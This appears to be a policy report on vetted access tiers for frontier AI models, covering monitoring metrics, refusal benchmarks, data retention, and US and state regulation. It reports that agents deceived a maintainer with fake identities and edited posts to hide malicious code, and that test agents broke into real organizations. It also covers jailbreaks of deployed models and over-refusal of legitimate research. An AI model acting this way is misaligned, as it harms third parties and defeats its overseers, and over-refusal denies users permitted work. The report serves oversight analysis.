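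Contractors might inherit access from their clients. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agreements to include contractors, with good reason, because contractors do much of the work. But a contractor serves many clients, and an exemption written for one can spread to the rest. Anthropic requires an outside testing firm to apply for itself and treats unapproved work for customers as grounds for removal. In Anthropic's two upper tiers, a member can add only people on the team named in the member's application. A statute could likewise provide that access does not pass by contract. The contractor would have to qualify in its own name and use the exemption only on systems that the client lists, and it would lose the exemption when the contract ends.

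Small operators may receive access but have nobody to use it. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that small governments, including tribal ones, can ask Anthropic for up to $100,000 in Claude credits, but a town without a security team still needs somebody to run the model and make the repairs. The exemption should provide money for repairs and let a small operator nominate a provider to work on its systems. The provider would need its own approval, so contractors could not use the exemption to get access without it. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest paying for engineers to work inside such organizations. They cite a federal health research program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

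Exemptions also tend to last longer than the reasons for them. When Anthropic merged Glasswing into its new tiers, it moved existing members to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models. A power company that joined in June could therefore hold the highest tier, while an identical company applying in October would need a full review. The exemption keeps members from losing a tool in the middle of a repair, but it should expire after a fixed period.

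NSPM-11 contains a useful model for such a limit. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to one year. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The White House set no limit on renewals, so an access statute that borrows this clause should require new evidence for each renewal. Emergency access needs a much shorter limit, perhaps 72 hours. A named official should approve any extension, and a reviewer should read the logs afterwards.

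## Monitoring use and testing whether the tiers hold

A developer that sorts users into tiers still has to check whether the sorting works. Tests before release show how the safeguards handle prepared requests, but not who is using an account three months later or how long someone could keep using a stolen one.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
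| Harmful requests answered | Share of harmful test requests that get a real answer, tier by tier | Ordinary access only, unless the developer admits the tester to higher tiers |
| Legitimate requests refused | Share of permitted requests that the model or its filters block, tier by tier | The same, plus complaints from members |
| Accounts misused | Confirmed cases per 1,000 admitted users, with stolen accounts counted separately | Very little without access to the developer's records |
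| Time to revoke access | Hours from first misuse to discovery, then from discovery to complete loss of access | Only what incident reports disclose, or a drill that the developer permits |
| Harm traced to admitted users | Incidents that investigators connect to a member of a tier | Some cases, through victims and police |

Anyone with an ordinary account can check the first two measures at the ordinary tier. Results for higher tiers, such as Anthropic's on CyScenarioBench, come mostly from the developers.

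A low count of misused accounts is hard to interpret because monitoring may have missed most of them. A developer can estimate the share it misses by having testers misuse some accounts without telling the monitoring staff. Suppose the staff catch 12 of 20 planted accounts and also find six real cases. If real attackers are about as easy to catch as the testers, there were around ten real cases in total. Careful attackers are probably harder to catch, so the true number may be higher.

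Harm is the hardest to measure because a victim sees the attack but not the model used in it. Investigators need the developer's records to link the two, and those records may no longer exist.

### BioTIER

The broadest outside test of the first two measures covers biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built BioTIER to check whether models refuse dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones. As Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues explain in *BioTIER* (2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The prompts belong to three classes:

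| Class | Prompts | Examples | Ordinary users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about sensitive subjects | Answer | Answer |

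The one exception in the first class is for specially vetted researchers who test whether a developer has removed the knowledge.

Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, using ordinary access. On the 398 prompts in the first two classes, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models, at 47.1%. Under-refusal was therefore common, and worst among older, smaller and open-weight models.

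Over-refusal was rarer. Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. Ten of the 24 themes in that class are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and the wrongful refusals clustered there, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

Averages can also hide a gap. Most models answered every prompt on one theme in the most dangerous class, and that theme accounted for over 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, for safety reasons.

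In July, Marshall and colleagues retested four models that they had first tested in May:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the harmless prompts. Gemini's improvement came with a switch to refusals by filters outside the model, which suggests Google made it safer without making it much less useful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes the changes as a reason to test often, and the organization publishes a tracker of refusal rates. A regulator that relies on a release-day test may be relying on safeguards the developer has since changed.

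BioTIER records whether a model gave a real answer, but not whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, so some of those answers may have been useless. Still, one company's strict refusals offer little protection if a comparably skilled model elsewhere will answer.

The benchmark also hasn't tested the column for verified researchers. A test of that tier would have to score the classes separately, because a model should refuse the 149 prompts in the middle class when they come from the public but answer them for a verified virologist. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398 dangerous prompts on average, so it must have refused at least 134 of those 149. A virologist who passed the checks but got the ordinary safeguards would gain almost nothing.

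Longer tasks produce more over-refusal. A team led by Wintermute (2026) gave 16 combinations of models and agent software 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Filters that acted before the model began to reason caused most refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91, and attributes this to the tasks' surface wording. If so, stricter filters would mostly block more researchers. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, so they probably understate how often a working laboratory would meet refusals.

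Outsiders can sometimes tell which safeguard caused a refusal. *RefusalBench*, a test of 19 models in May 2026, found that 99.8% of strict refusals through Anthropic's API carried the same reason code. It attributed the high refusal rate more to the access path than to the model's weights.

Evaluators have also found ways around the safeguards of deployed models, so a good score on plainly worded questions is only a minimum requirement.

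### Why monitoring conflicts with confidentiality

Developers need records of use to find misused accounts. Many business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Filters can still check each exchange, but they can't connect it to earlier ones.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer retention.

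Security firms have good reason to resist. A penetration tester's conversations may include a client's network layout, working passwords and unrepaired flaws. A month of such conversations from many firms would be very valuable to a thief, and a firm's contracts may forbid sharing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes similar problems reported by customers in other regulated industries. If another company holds their data, they must notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

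Under Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo's security chief, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, welcomed an arrangement that lets the bank keep custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

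OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI can't read the conversation behind an alert, but it learns the alert's category and severity and can act against the account based on them. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant records.

These designs protect confidentiality well, but they weaken investigation. A warning sent to the customer works against a dishonest employee at an honest company, but fails if the whole company is a front or a thief controls the account that receives warnings. OpenAI's limited signal helps with this, though OpenAI may have to suspend a customer on evidence it can't examine, and the customer may have to give up some confidentiality to clear itself. Separate storage might also make it harder to notice one attacker using accounts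 at several companies.

A more immediate gap is that some members can have both weaker filters and no stored conversations. Anthropic's published programme terms treat customer-held storage as not yet generally available, but organizations exempt from retention can already use the vetted cybersecurity tiers. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings, only exempt organizations can join. A safer rule would end the exemption for the upper tiers once customer-held storage is available, and require that the developer receive at least a minimal alert.

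### Vetting a person does not vet the model

An honest, competent member may still run an agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps) that attacks somebody else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents try to break into simulated networks. AISI gave them access to the open internet and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as trusted testers are allowed to do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organizations.

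In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

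Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often members would see such behaviour, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared impossible within the rules, and it can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

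Anthropic found similar failures in its own tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which models broke into three organizations in total. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was simulated and offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. A vetting programme would admit testers like these.

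A filter that stops a dishonest user also stops some harmful actions by an honest user's agent. Removing the filter for a trusted user removes both protections, and vetting replaces only the first. AISI's settings are not sold commercially, and Anthropic's upper tiers still block some attacks, so members' agents may behave better than agents run with AISI's settings. Training can also help, but even at GPT‑6 Cyber's 0.07% rate of scope violations, a team that ran 1,000 independent tests would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation.

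A tier that reduces safeguards should therefore add controls on the agent:

- The network should let the agent reach only the systems that the owner has agreed to have tested, plus any download sites it needs.
- Software should watch each run as it happens and be able to stop it.
- A person should approve any message to a stranger, any new account and any code that the agent wants to publish.

AISI is adopting versions of the first two. Where members only attest to their network controls, as in Anthropic's upper tiers, an auditor could test those controls by asking an agent to contact a harmless address outside the permitted list.

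### Unauthorized access and revocation

Unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from another company's data leak. They built simple websites with the model and, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), avoided security work to reduce the risk of detection. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

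IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes security specialist Jake Williams, who argued that failing to detect the unauthorized users would be wildly irresponsible if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied. The criticism is fair, though filters that look for attacks would have found little in requests for simple websites. Detection would have depended on signs such as an unfamiliar device or a contractor's account doing work unrelated to the contract.

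Anthropic has since introduced 30-day retention, searches for stolen credentials and stricter sign-in rules for vetted members. These all address this kind of failure, but Anthropic explained the retention rule by citing stolen customer credentials in general, not the April case. The new rules for members also may not cover contractors, who need the same controls if they can reach the same models.

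A misused account stays open until someone discovers the misuse, decides how to respond and cuts off access. Discovery seems to take the longest. AISI contained its incident within an hour of an alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. The earliest break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 dated from April, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed. A developer that reports only how quickly it responds to alerts leaves out most of the delay.

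Cutting off access can also be incomplete. A member of Anthropic's programme may use the models through Anthropic's console and several linked cloud accounts, so a withdrawal has to reach all of them and cover the right models. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that when a US order shut down other versions of Mythos in June, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. A withdrawal notice should name every affected model and account, and honest members should have a way to retrieve unfinished findings.

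### Warning signs and what to do

| Warning sign | Step to take |
|---|---|
| A vetted account appears on an unfamiliar device or does work unrelated to its approved purpose | Suspend it and phone a contact whom the organization named in advance |
| Refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts change without explanation | Retest every tier and find the change before admitting more users |
| Harmful answers cluster in one topic | Restrict that topic in every affected tier until the filter works |
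| Members report more blocked work | Have specialists review a sample and correct the filter, without moving members to a riskier tier |
| An agent contacts a person or system outside its approved scope | Stop the run, cut its network connection and warn whoever it contacted |
| Monitoring finds no misuse for months | Plant test accounts and count how many the staff catch |
| A victim or journalist reports misuse first | Search earlier records for the same pattern and fix the monitoring that missed it |
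| A suspended test account still works through any route | Close that route and repeat the drill before approving new members |

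## When government decides who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which customers could use their most capable models. That month the US government set up a voluntary process for reviewing such models, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of them, and asked OpenAI to offer a third only to customers the government had approved.

### The executive order of June 2

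The White House order that promotes access for rural hospitals and local utilities, Executive Order 14409, also creates a government preview of powerful models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. (State AI laws are the subject of an earlier order, Executive Order 14365.)

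The order's text places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners. Some news reports, including Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model before everyone else gets it.

Developers can decline to take part. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company left off the partner list can't base a lawsuit on the order.

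Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that this version also disclaimed any mandatory authority, but a few last-minute calls stopped it. Business Standard reports that officials had also considered mandatory approval, and that one draft allowed a 90-day review. The length of a review matters because developers release new models so often. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier models at 49 days in early 2026. A full 30-day preview would take up about 60% of that gap, and a 90-day review would have exceeded it. The actual delay could be shorter, since a developer can continue its own tests during the preview.

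The order covers only models that are good at cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone engineer a pathogen but lacked that ability would not be covered. Agencies had 60 days to design the process, so the other events of June took place before it existed. A legal commentary on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), predicted that taking part might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny.

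### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government. Since Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

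The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

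Lutnick's letter was binding and invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute the Commerce Department uses to control exports of civilian technology with military uses. It was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, mostly in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

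It is doubtful that the law covers the use of a hosted model. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the model's weights the clearest example of such technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning every conversation only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted.

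Under the broadest theory, letting someone use the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it isn't, because a user sends a prompt and reads a reply without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

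The regulation Lutnick cited doesn't fit well either. It concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members thought existing law didn't cover it. He still considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access.

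No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the directive. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger must show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

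### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. Fortune (2026) counts more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies on the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter kept the controls for every organization outside the annex. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the less restricted model came back first. Officials doubted the filters that protected the public version, and those filters matter much less when access is limited to a short list of vetted defenders.

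OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol the same day and limited access to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the limit as a response to a government request. OpenAI also justified it by saying that Sol might pose unforeseen risks when people combined it with other tools. It released Sol publicly on July 9, 13 days after the announcement.

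Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter included three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

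| Step | Legal basis | What it required | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Agencies had to design a process that developers could choose to join | The order creates no right to sue |
| Directive, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act | Anthropic needed a license to give foreign nationals access | Apply for a license, or sue |
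| Mythos 5 exemption, June 26 | The same act | Listed organizations needed no license, but controls continued for everyone else | No published way to apply for the list |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol preview, June 26 | A government request | Nothing in law, though OpenAI complied | No formal decision to appeal |
| Withdrawal, June 30 | Export Control Reform Act | Anthropic had to keep its commitments or risk new controls | The letter provides no hearing or appeal |

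Customers were in a weaker position than the developers. Anthropic could negotiate every day with officials who wanted a settlement, while Legion, a customer with a contract for Fable 5, had no part in the talks. Its only formal option was a lawsuit.

### The trusted-partner list

The administration has revealed little about how it chooses trusted partners. The executive order gives only a purpose, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick referred to "appropriate safeguards" and an assessment of diversion risks, meaning the chance that a model or its abilities would reach the wrong people. Anthropic described the organizations approved for Mythos 5 as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A regional bank could not tell from this whether it qualifies, or what to change if it doesn't.

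It is also unclear who runs the list. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for the process and gives Commerce only a consulting role, yet Commerce issued the list for Mythos 5. The approved customers for GPT‑5.6 Sol were a much smaller group, and OpenAI did not name them. A company approved for one model therefore could not know whether it could use the next.

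In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases. Both statements could be true, since approving a customer is different from approving a release. The denial is harder to square with a post by Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

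The administration finished its review process in August but kept the process and its tests classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing a report by Axios, says the process remains voluntary and exempts open-source models. These releases are the hardest to correct, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

By early September, the list had become formal enough that companies were competing to join it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and the program as a mystery to people outside the administration. Members get the same head start over competitors that Glasswing's partners had.

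### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

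The external auditors are the most useful addition. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, and a respected auditor's report could have narrowed that dispute. But the government can disregard an auditor's findings, and a company that ignores its auditor faces no legal penalty under the accord. The reported terms also don't cover which customers get access, so they don't help a company left off the trusted-partner list.

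### Was the vetting justified?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made the security case for the directive. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The underlying argument is reasonable, since anyone who gets around Fable's filters could use the abilities it shares with Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself considered those abilities too dangerous for the public. A company earning money from a model also has a reason to play down such a discovery.

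The evidence for this jailbreak looks weak. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT‑5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results, and those models stayed available. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He claims that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the directive, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, the Winnipeg Free Press version of the Associated Press report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

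Still, these tests compared the models only on what the researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which Mythos-class models do unusually well. Weaker models found the same minor flaws, but Fable 5 might still have found worse ones in a browser or an operating system. The government may have had evidence that it would, but it published none, so Stamos has the better argument on the public record.

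The outcome partly supports each side. Under pressure, Anthropic produced a better filter in less than three weeks. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its directive had treated as inadequate.

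Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to sort users. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order shut out hospital staff in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the filter. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, so Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours, but it had no reliable way to block foreigners without also blocking Americans.

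Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. When Trump signed the executive order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could use partner selection against companies it was in conflict with (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). OpenAI's restriction two weeks after the directive is some evidence against the critics' suspicion, since OpenAI had no such dispute. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. If Anthropic had already refused a request, as Sacks claims, that would explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell because the government hasn't published its reasons.

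OpenAI accepted the restriction on GPT‑5.6 Sol as a temporary step but objected to making government approval of customers "the long-term default". That restriction did prove temporary, but the administration was reportedly choosing customers for later models in July and had formalized its review by August. OpenAI has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers, and it also excludes people at its discretion through its Daybreak tiers. Still, those it rejects can go to Anthropic or Google, while rejection by the government may shut a customer out of every leading American model.

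*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that these models matter to national security but raises a broader concern that a few officials will decide who may use them, on terms nobody else can see. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the AI Office can demand information from a developer or evaluate its model. RUSI also predicted that without a shared standard, each developer would have to negotiate alone.

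Events have largely confirmed this. Lutnick's directive became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, Anthropic's full commitments remain undisclosed, and the government's test is classified. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published set of test attacks would help attackers and could end up in a model's training data. But a government can describe the ability it is worried about without publishing the test, as OpenAI does in its definition of a Critical model.

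### What a statute would have to supply

Several parties to the dispute want Congress to act. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that officials were picking companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." A statute would need four things that the government's actions in June lacked.

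A government that decides who gets access would need published criteria for restricting a model and for admitting a trusted partner. A restriction should depend on what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much it adds to what people can already do with other models. A partner should qualify based on its work and its security, much as applicants to Anthropic's vetting program do. If a model meets the criteria for a restriction, the same restriction should apply to every comparable model, whoever made it.

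The second requirement is deadlines. The 30-day preview should end automatically unless a named official extends it, and the period when only trusted partners have the model needs its own time limit. Organizations that apply to become partners should get an answer by a fixed date. An emergency suspension could take effect immediately but should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the government renews it with new evidence.

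Officials should also have to give reasons. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, and any classified evidence should go to its employees who have security clearance. The public should get a summary. Rejected partners should also get reasons, and so should applicants whom companies reject from their own tiers.

Someone independent has to review the decision quickly. The ban that Legion sued over ended before any court could rule on it. A panel with technical staff could hear the developer and affected customers within days, and either side could then go to court. Judges already examine classified evidence in private in other national security cases.

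When a dangerous model is already public, the government can suspend access first and hold the review afterwards, as with a suspended account. This addresses the main objection to such procedures, that they would slow the government down. Officials might also worry that companies would use the reviews to delay every restriction, so a suspension should stay in force until the panel decides or the deadline passes.

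Under these rules, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of June 12. It would have had to identify the jailbreak in writing and consider a narrower measure, such as sending risky coding requests to an older model, as Anthropic now does when it blocks a request to Fable 5. Within a few days, independent testers would have tried the same tasks on GPT‑5.5, and then tried the jailbreak on harder code. If Fable 5 had found nothing that GPT‑5.5 missed, the suspension would have ended. If it had found much more, Anthropic would have had to keep the model restricted, for reasons known to the public, until the filter worked.

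## State AI laws and where they could conflict with federal tiers

Congress has not passed a law on who gets access to powerful models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the companies that build them. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None specifies who may use a model, although several provisions affect access tiers indirectly.

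### What the four main laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and places duties on frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

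All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fines apply only to large developers.

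New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and impose most of the same duties. New York's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

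Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor may read unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

California took a softer approach to audits in a second law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

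| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | January 1, 2027, with criteria for auditors due a year later |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration | All of these, plus an annual audit | Designated auditors report to the state each year |
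| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Largest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Loss of designation |
| Closest provision on access | Developers must publish general restrictions on use | The same, and no operating without registration | The same as New York | None |

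### How these laws affect access tiers

Transparency reports must include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on using the model. So a developer would have to describe a rule that only vetted users can get exploits from the model. It probably wouldn't have to name the companies on a government list of trusted partners, because a list of names is not a general condition.

The duty to follow a published framework goes further. If a developer promises in its framework that only approved laboratories can get help with dangerous pathogens, but then sells that help to anyone, the state attorney general could seek a penalty, even though no state legislature wrote the access rule. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will also check whether large developers follow their frameworks. These audits could give outsiders their first regular evidence on whether companies apply their own tiers,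 but a company can avoid this scrutiny by leaving the tiers out of its framework.

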